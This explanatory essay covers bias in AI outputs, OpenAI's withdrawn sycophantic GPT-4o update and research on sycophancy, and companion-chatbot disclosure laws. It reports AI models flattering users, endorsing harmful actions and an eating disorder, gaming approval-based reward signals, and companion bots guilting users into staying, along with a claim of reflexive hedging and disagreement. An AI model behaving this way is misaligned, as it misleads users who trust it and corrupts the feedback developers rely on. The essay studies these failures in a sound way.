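The portraits may also mislead because they show what is typical and leave out variation. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that different mixes of faces can produce similar portraits, so a viewer may not be able to tell a moderate majority of men from a near-total one. A table of percentages would show that difference. They also warn that the portraits could reinforce stereotypes if people share them without an explanation. Everyone in the experiment saw evidence of a biased generator, so the results do not show whether viewers would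 recognize a fair one. Some participants may have reported biases they already expected to find.

### Teaching users to recognize a stereotype

A user who knows about the pattern still has to decide whether to use a particular picture. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 103 people to choose pictures of disabled people for a presentation. Each person rated ten AI-generated images, eight of which contained a stereotype, such as a person who looked pitiful or had superhuman powers. Before rating the same images again, some people read a page explaining the stereotypes, some got an AI system's comments on each image, some got both, and some got neither.

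People who read the page became less willing to use the stereotyped images, and their average ratings fell by about 0.6 points out of 7. The page had no detectable effect on ratings of the other images, so it does not seem to have made people warier of images in general, although each person rated only two images without stereotypes. The AI comments had no reliable effect, and some people followed them even when the comments were wrong, so a tool for detecting bias can lead people to rely on it too much.

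People who read the page also became less confident that they could judge the images. The researchers suggest these readers had learned how complicated the subject was. Others recognized a stereotype but wanted the picture anyway, because they thought the person in it had to "look" disabled. In a follow-up with ten people, some identified a stereotype but could not write a prompt that removed it.

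Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, tried to help earlier, when people write the prompt. Their tool warned users about bias in their wording and suggested alternatives. In response to a request for beautiful girls in the forest, for example, it warned about objectifying women and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest".

Among 344 people, those who got this coaching were more aware of algorithmic bias than those who got none. They were also more confident about writing effective prompts than people with no coaching or with general advice on adding detail. They reported that they could better match their trust to the system's trustworthiness, but the researchers did not compare their trust with the system's performance.

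The coaching also frustrated people, according to Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026). Some resented being rebuked, and one got a warning for requesting "a cute toad". Others complained that the tool criticized their prompts and then produced biased images. A better prompt cannot fully correct the bias the generator learned, and a reworded prompt such as "enchanting individuals" does not quite match the user's request.

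Some bias may enter after the user writes a prompt, because many image systems rewrite it before producing the picture. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examines this step as a cause of bias. Users who never see the rewritten prompt may blame their own wording, so showing it to them would be a simple improvement.

### Offering both translations

An interface can sometimes show users a choice that the system would otherwise make without their knowledge. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "she is a doctor" or "he is a doctor", because the pronoun has no gender. Google Translate used to give only one translation, and it tended to choose "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) explains that the system had learned from hundreds of millions of translations on the web and had repeated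 their biases. Google Translate began to offer both the feminine and masculine translations for Turkish sentences and for single words in several other language pairs.

Users can benefit from this display without knowing anything about training data or suspecting a bias. They see that the original left the gender open and can choose the form that fits the person they mean. But the display does not show which form the system would have chosen by itself, so users learn little about how the system might be biased elsewhere.

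There is good evidence that the translations changed. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, reports that the original method failed to offer both forms for up to 40% of eligible requests. It produced the feminine and masculine translations separately, and they often differed in more than gender. The newer method works in sequence:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
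2. It checks whether the translation has added a gender that the original leaves open.
3. If so, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender.
4. The system checks that the two versions differ only in gender before showing them.

Google measured how much each method reduced the number of translations that added an unspecified gender, compared with the system that offered only one form. For Turkish, the old method reduced that number by 60% and the new one by 95%. When the system offered both forms, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Google did not report whether users chose differently or became more aware of bias.

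Gendered translations are also unevenly available. Google Translate offers both forms for single words in more languages than it does for short sentences, according to Google's help page *Get gendered translations*. In an example from *Translate With Care* (2025), it still produced "he loves jazz music" in a sentence about a bride and groom at a concert. When Google Translate cannot offer every form, it may display the message "Gender-specific translations are limited", which at least alerts users that another translation may be correct.

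Longer texts are harder because the number of gender combinations grows quickly. A letter that mentions ten people of unspecified gender has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible translations. It would be more practical to let the user choose each person's gender. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, developed a method for producing the alternatives, intended for this kind of interface.

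Chatbots also translate, but they do not reliably offer a choice of gendered forms. *ConGA* (2026) found that two language models mostly used masculine forms when the English original left the gender open. Asking for alternatives helps only partly. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT translated 50 sentences into Italian with instructions to give every possible gender. It omitted valid alternatives for half the sentences, and every missing alternative contained a feminine form. A user who had asked for all the options would reasonably assume the list was complete.

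### Users who look for bias together

People can also look beyond a single output by pooling what they have seen. In user-led auditing, ordinary users test a system, compare results and report the patterns they find, which may include problems its developers missed. Mack and colleagues mention a TikTok user who pointed out that the image generator Midjourney overwhelmingly depicted autistic people as white men. They also cite research in which people from marginalized groups were more likely to identify images biased against such groups.

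A tool called MIRAGE lets users compare what several image generators produce from the same prompt, and Google's AI Test Kitchen invited people to try chatbots and report problems. *Vipera* (2025) presents a tool that combines visual aids with suggestions from a language model to make audits of image generators more systematic.

User audits have sometimes changed a system. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they posted pairs of test photographs to demonstrate it. The company ran tests that found a small preference for white faces, and in 2021 it began showing ordinary-sized photographs uncropped on its mobile apps. Measuring the bias required systematic testing because people are more likely to share striking examples than unremarkable ones.

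Such outcomes depend on the company's willingness to act, and Mack and colleagues note that users have few ways to influence a model directly. Reports can also mislead a company that is willing to act. If 900 people from group A and 100 from group B each used the lopsided rule once and reported every error, the company would receive 45 complaints from group A and 30 from group B. Group A would appear to have the bigger problem, although its error rate is one sixth of group B's. To avoid this mistake, a reporting tool also has to record how many people in each group got the right answer.

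## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

Chatbot companies also collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual replies, and can use them to train the model. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within days it withdrew the new version for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

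Sycophancy makes a chatbot's approval less informative. Suppose 100 people ask whether they behaved well in a quarrel, and half of them did. A chatbot that reassures 90% of the people in the right and 10% of the people in the wrong approves of 50 people, five of them mistakenly. If it still reassures 90% of the people in the right but also half of the people in the wrong, it approves of 70, 25 of them mistakenly. Users who take the approval at face value rely on it too much. If they instead ignore all approval because they have heard that chatbots flatter everybody, they also disregard the 45 correct answers.

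### What changed and why OpenAI released it

OpenAI gave its own version of events twice, first in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and then, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but likened the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

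Besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them.

The new version combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier chats and newer data. One change added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

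OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) has since provided some evidence, using two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. Models tended to agree more when they had information about the user. Stored user profiles had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

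Before release, OpenAI put the update through automated tests, safety tests and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. It then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But no release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

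The only warning came from testers in the hands-on sessions. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results are good.
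- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more, and volunteers try some versions early.
- Training gives more weight to long-term satisfaction.
- Users get a choice of default personalities.
- The company announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

The last promise matters most for users' understanding. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A user who had learned over months how far to trust ChatGPT's opinion of her writing was now asking a different model without being told.

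### How training on approval rewards agreement

A language model first learns from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next, and this is where approval enters:

1. The model receives a request and writes several possible replies.
2. Reward signals score each reply, for instance for accuracy, safety and how much users would like it.
3. The developer combines the scores, giving each signal a weight.
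4. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The process repeats over a great many requests.

Users never see these practice replies, so developers commonly train a second model to predict how people would rate them. Its predictions have the same weaknesses as the ratings. People rate a reply just after reading it, before they know whether the advice works, and they often ask questions because they can't judge the answers themselves. If replies that agree with users get a few more thumbs-up, the chatbot learns to agree, whether or not its answers improve. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such models as learning to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable".

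In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main reward signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while the user-feedback signal scores the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once user feedback carries more than half the weight. If two changes each add 30 points to that weight, developers who test them one at a time will see the candid reply score higher both times, and only the combination will reverse the result. This matches OpenAI's description of changes that looked good individually. Even a small difference in score can have a large effect on the model's behaviour, because training keeps pushing it towards the higher-scoring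 reply.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the flattery because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same kind of evidence that had helped make the model flatter users.

### Whether people notice sycophantic advice

Users complained about the April update within days, but its flattery was crude, and milder sycophancy seems much harder to notice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people who ask for advice.

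The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 prompts. They used another model to classify whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

- On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper puts the models 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points.
- The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum's verdict was that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51%.
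- On statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

According to the paper's headline figure, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For the general questions and the harmful actions, however, the rates cover only replies that took an explicit position. A typical model took one for 29% of the general questions and 22% of the harmful actions, so it openly endorsed roughly one harmful action in ten, which is still a lot for a product that people consult about their lives.

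Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person asking about a conflict, in cases where Reddit users had blamed that person. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The table shows the difference sycophancy made on seven-point scales.

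| Experiment | People | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. After critical advice, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault in messages to the other person, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. The paper's 2025 preprint covers only two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, so older reports give slightly different figures.

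Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also rated the sycophantic AI 6 to 9% higher for trust and were 13% more willing to come back to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. When told that the advice came from an AI, people trusted it less than advice said to come from a human, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

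The experiments have two weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical chatbots persuading people to apologize. Also, nobody established who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some of the people who felt less need to apologize may have been right. The imagined conflicts don't have this second problem because Reddit users had already judged them, although by the standards of one mostly American forum.

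### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

OpenAI wanted the April update to make ChatGPT's personality feel more intuitive. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) tested whether changing a model's personality can make its answers worse.

They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version. The warm models made more errors on all four tests:

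| Test | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. This is worrying for companion chatbots, because users often confide in them when unhappy.

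To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong, much as OpenAI did.

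A friendly tone may be fairly harmless if the content stays the same. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm style did not change how people judged the conflict, although people were more likely to accept wrong answers from Yazan and colleagues' friendly chatbot. The training experiment points to a different danger, that the content changes along with the tone. It doesn't show that this must happen, because the method was simple, the models date from 2024, and a commercial developer can reward accuracy as well as warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but did not test this.

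### Making the model itself more honest

Confidence labels and source links rely on the user to catch errors. Developers can also try to make the model err less or answer "I don't know" more often.

Ordinary scoring discourages such admissions. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of success is worth more than "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs three points. With probability *p* of being right, the model gains from answering only if

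*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 75%.

The developer can set this threshold by changing the penalty. But under this rule a model should not answer a question it would get right 70% of the time, so the user loses some correct answers. The method also needs a model that can estimate its own chance of being right, which is again the problem of confidence calibration. And it conflicts with training on approval, because people tend to rate text lower when it expresses uncertainty.

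Tests for sycophancy are easier to build. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question with and without a mistaken belief attached, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." They measured sycophancy by how much the errors increased when the belief was included. In other tests, the user objects after the model answers correctly. Personal advice may have no correct answer, so testers can use Cheng and colleagues' endorsement rate instead, but they need a human standard to compare it with. Outsiders now run such tests too. Sina's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports one by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute.

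These tests need to include both right and mistaken users, because a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score if all the users were mistaken.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, first published in 2024. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants the framework to be public so that more people can understand AI and help shape it. Users can look up in the Spec how a model should behave, but not whether it does. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and *SpecEval* (2025) uses the GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between developers' rules and how their models behave.

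OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the guidance relevant to sycophancy. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like to hear it.

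In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage on what a model should do when people want something they may regret. According to the passage, a model fails people if it "optimizes for immediate approval" or if it privately decides what they really want. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out the likely consequences, but the user decides. Mowshowitz finds the new version much like the old one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

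### Whether sycophancy has fallen since

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that sycophancy has grown, and the evidence as a whole does not show a general fall. TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian magazine report, describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London, published in November, in which popular models could quickly abandon established climate science when users objected.

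OpenAI's figures are more encouraging but less specific. Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the whole Model Spec. That average covers many rules besides the one on sycophancy, so a model could score well and still flatter people. OpenAI admitted in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

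Horn (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, writing that current models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding caveats and small disagreements when the right answer is simply yes or no. Horn suspects that this may be an attempt to avoid sycophancy, and finds it less bad than GPT-4o's flattery. This is one person's impression, but the habit would do similar damage, because users would learn no more from constant objections than from constant praise.

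### Whether approval shows that users benefit

One argument for agreeable chatbots is that they give people what they want. Participants in the live chats rated sycophantic advice higher and wanted more of it, and a company that overrules such preferences has to claim that it knows better than its customers. People also sometimes need encouragement, for example after failing an exam. OpenAI argued in its first account that no single default personality could suit 500 million people, and that users should have more control.

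This defence works best when people know what they are choosing. Someone who picks a cheerful personality, or asks for the best case for her plan, can allow for that when she reads the answer. The people who called a sycophantic chatbot "objective" had made no such choice; they wanted an outside opinion and thought they had received one. Their ratings show that they enjoyed the reply, but not whether they would have wanted it if they had known how readily the chatbot would agree with the opposite account.

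User ratings are still useful evidence of some things. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People can also judge well whether a reply was clear or answered their question. They are poorly placed to judge a medical claim or whether they are in the right in a quarrel, so a developer could give their ratings much less weight on such subjects.

OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction addresses part of the problem, because a user who followed bad business advice may realize it was bad a year later. It helps less with personal conflicts. A man who lost a friend because he never apologized may still be satisfied with the chatbot that told him he was right, and OpenAI has no rating from the friend.

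## Reminding companion chatbot users that it is not a person

A companion chatbot keeps up something like a friendship or romance with its user, remembering earlier conversations and asking how the user feels. Replika, launched in 2017, lets people name their companion, design its appearance and decide whether it is a friend or a partner. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024. People also use general assistants for company. In earlier studies cited in the paper, about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion.

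Several US states now require companies to remind users that a companion chatbot is not a person. Critics say that most users already know this and that the reminder could hurt some of them.

### What a companion user needs to understand

When a companion chatbot writes "I missed you today," it produces that sentence the same way it would produce a recipe. It has not spent the day missing anyone. In practice, no friend is there to notice that the user has stopped eating or to come to the door.

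Users also need to know what the system remembers. A companion may store what they confide and use it in later conversations. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo points out that many people tell companions things they would otherwise tell only a therapist, but companion platforms do not have a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality.

Finally, the company may gain from longer use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, mention that Replika advertises subscriptions and rewards users for engagement. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor of a New York bill described chatbots that act sad when young users leave, using guilt to prolong the conversation. A young user who believes the sadness is real may stay out of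 kindness, but she has a reason to close the app if she knows that a company profits when she stays.

Someone who trusts a companion chatbot too much may rely on it in a crisis when she needs a person. Too little trust can also do harm, because a user who dismisses everything "a bot" writes may ignore a correct referral to a crisis line or miss comfort that would have helped. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a pilot programme in New York that reported a decline in loneliness after nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot.

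### The reminder rules in New York and California

New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots in May 2025, Pluribus News reported, and its rules took effect that November. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* reproduces the definitions. An "AI companion" is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

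- keeping information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged
- asking emotional questions that go beyond a reply to the user
- sustaining a dialogue about personal matters.

The law protects adults and children who use a companion chatbot for personal purposes within the state. It excludes customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could argue that this last exception covers its general assistant, even if some users regularly confide in it.

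The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires companion chatbot companies to give users a "clear and conspicuous" notice, spoken or written, that they are "not communicating with a human". Companies must give it when an interaction begins, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Higley's article describes a longer notice, which adds that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the section does not require this statement.

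Someone who opens the app a dozen times a day for five minutes each time may therefore see the notice once, while someone who chats from 8 p.m. to 3 a.m. should see it at 8 p.m., 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. The definitions do not specify how long a pause ends an interaction, so it is unclear whether a break for dinner restarts the three hours.

California's Senate Bill 243 has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company must notify adults that a companion chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. An app that clearly presents itself as AI may never have to show this notice. If the company knows a user is under 18, it must do more, including reminding them to take a break.

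| | New York, all users | California, all users | California, known minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the notice is due | At the start, at most once a day, then at least every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At least every three hours, besides a basic disclosure |
| What it has to state | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | The same, with a reminder to take a break |

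If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, both states also require the company to refer them to a crisis service. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require some disclosure that the user is dealing with AI, but only some require repeated notices. Washington goes furthest by requiring companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age.

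### From reminders to limits on features

Ten of the twelve laws also had special protections for minors by then, and the two largest states soon went further. On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text. From July 2027, a companion that admits children has to start with these settings, which only a parent can change:

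- It does not carry earlier conversations over into new ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most an hour.
- The child can chat for at most two hours a day in total.

Users aged 16 and 17 can return to a stored conversation, as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling a child that it is human or has emotions, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. A company that does not determine its users' ages must give all of them the protections meant for children.

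Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors. It still requires companies to tell children they are dealing with AI, but the notice must be repeated "periodically" during long interactions instead of every three hours. With sessions limited to an hour, the three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared. The new notice must be one a child can understand, and companies must test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features.

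Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties begin on 1 July. Its text repeals the old reminder requirement without a similar delay, so California seems to have no reminder requirement specifically for minors in the first half of 2027. The general rule for chatbots that could pass as human still applies.

New York's S9051B, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), was signed on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists twelve kinds of chatbot feature that companies may not offer to minors. Some involve dangerous content, such as encouragement of self-harm, while others involve the simulated relationship. The chatbot may not suggest that it is alive or feels human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter, or ask unprompted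 questions about feelings. It also may not use personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

This law covers almost any chatbot that can hold a general conversation, and a company must treat users as minors until it has established that they are adults. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The 2025 reminder requirement also stays in force.

Critics object mainly to the law's breadth. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State warned the bill would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several categories are vague or undefined, which leaves it unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends".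 For example, a homework helper that writes "I think your second paragraph is stronger" may violate the ban on outputs framed as personal opinions, although the sentence seems harmless.

### Why lawmakers want reminders

Lawmakers worry that people will depend on companion chatbots when they need other people. Kristen Gonzalez, the New York senator who chairs the committee on internet and technology, defended the 2025 law as protection for vulnerable users against "the risks of digital companionship over direct support from real-people they can trust". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes companions as tools that simulate human connection and links their appeal to widespread loneliness.

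Reports linking ChatGPT and Character.AI, a companion platform, to deaths by suicide made the question of reminders more urgent. The reasoning behind them, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is that users who remember that the companion cannot feel anything for them should be less likely to become close to it or emotionally dependent on it.

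A reminder may help even users who already know that a companion chatbot is not a person, because they may lose sight of that fact after hours of affectionate conversation. Children may be less clear than adults about what the chatbot is. A reminder also interrupts a long session, which gives the user a natural moment to stop. It costs the company little, leaves adults free to carry on, and reaches vulnerable users without anyone having to identify them.

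The feature limits address a weakness of reminders, which can do little if the companion then spends three hours acting like a person who would be hurt if the user left. In its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), Common Sense Media, which campaigned for the New York bill, objects to chatbots that simulate companionship by acting like a person, engaging users emotionally and drawing on their data. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, SB 1119's three authors call the bill necessary to keep children safe.

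### The argument that reminders are useless or harmful

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Campos-Castillo challenged the reasoning behind reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that people who are close to a chatbot already know it is not a person, and that several studies have found that users form strong attachments despite knowing this. If so, a reminder would correct a mistake that few users make.

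They also think a reminder could strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they expect a machine not to judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Confiding in someone is known to increase closeness. Reminding a teenager that no human is listening might therefore encourage her to reveal more, which would also expose more of her private life to the company.

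Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could distress users. Some users take comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't human, which earlier research calls a "bittersweet paradox". Telling an isolated person that her only confidant is not a person could make her feel more alone. In the most extreme case, they fear that a user might think of suicide as a way to join the companion, and they point to a final message in which a young person expressed such a wish. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots and who had both written about moving to another reality. She acknowledges that it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both.

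The pair expect reminders to do less harm in a casual conversation than in an emotional one. They do not want to abolish reminders, but they want research on how to word them and when a company should withhold them.

Their argument has some tension in it. If users already know that the companion is a machine, a reminder tells them nothing new, so it can hurt only if bringing a familiar fact to mind changes how they feel. That is plausible. A widower knows that his wife is dead, but a form with a space for her signature may still upset him. But if a reminder can affect feelings at a bad moment, it might also help at a better one, for instance by prompting a user to ring a friend.

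Whether a reminder does more good than harm also depends on how many users are mistaken. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users believe that a person is writing to them, and the notice corrects all 20. If it upsets 5% of the other 980, it hurts 49. The result then depends on how badly those 49 are hurt and how harmful the false belief was to the 20. California's rule for adults reduces the problem by requiring a notice only where the product could mislead a reasonable person, but it doesn't help an unusually credulous user of an app that is openly presented as AI.

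### Whether knowledge prevents attachment

There is good evidence that people become attached to chatbots they know are software. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people, half Replika users and half ChatGPT users, and interviewed 30. All the survey participants had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Users described deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience. They valued it partly because, unlike a person, it was always available and never lost patience.

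Interviewing only heavy users limits the conclusion. People who avoided getting attached because they knew the chatbot was not a person would be less likely to spend three hours a week with it, so few of them would have qualified. The interviews show that people can know this and still be attached, but not that knowing it makes no difference.

Some evidence also supports the idea that people confide in chatbots because no human is listening. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' accounts, found that anonymity helped users open up and that they valued a safe place to vent. It also found that standardized replies could break the sense of authenticity they wanted. A reminder in fixed legal wording might do the same if it appeared during a painful conversation.

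### Feeling heard by a machine

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on single messages that separated who wrote a message from who the recipient thought wrote it. AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones. But recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI than when they believed it came from a person.

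Laestadius and Campos-Castillo can use this result to argue that a reminder takes away some of the comfort a lonely person came for. A lawmaker can use it to argue that the comfort rested partly on an illusion, and that someone who feels less heard by a machine may look for a friend, though the experiment does not show what people do next.

The study by Yin and colleagues is also quite different from a companion reminder. It compared people who thought the author was human with people who thought it was AI. Replika users already believe they are talking to an AI before they open the app, so a reminder cannot move them from the first group to the second. It can only make them think about what they already believe, which could have a much smaller effect.

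### What the companion trials found

If companions harmed nobody, there would be little reason to risk upsetting users with a notice. Randomized trials have produced mixed results on this.

A four-week trial assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. Neither the text or voice format nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

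People who used the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever version they had. Those who trusted the chatbot more and were more drawn to it also tended to be more dependent on it. Because participants chose how long to chat, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have chatted more. If heavy use causes the harm, the useful part of California's old reminder was the advice to take a break, and the statement that the chatbot is not human could be dropped.

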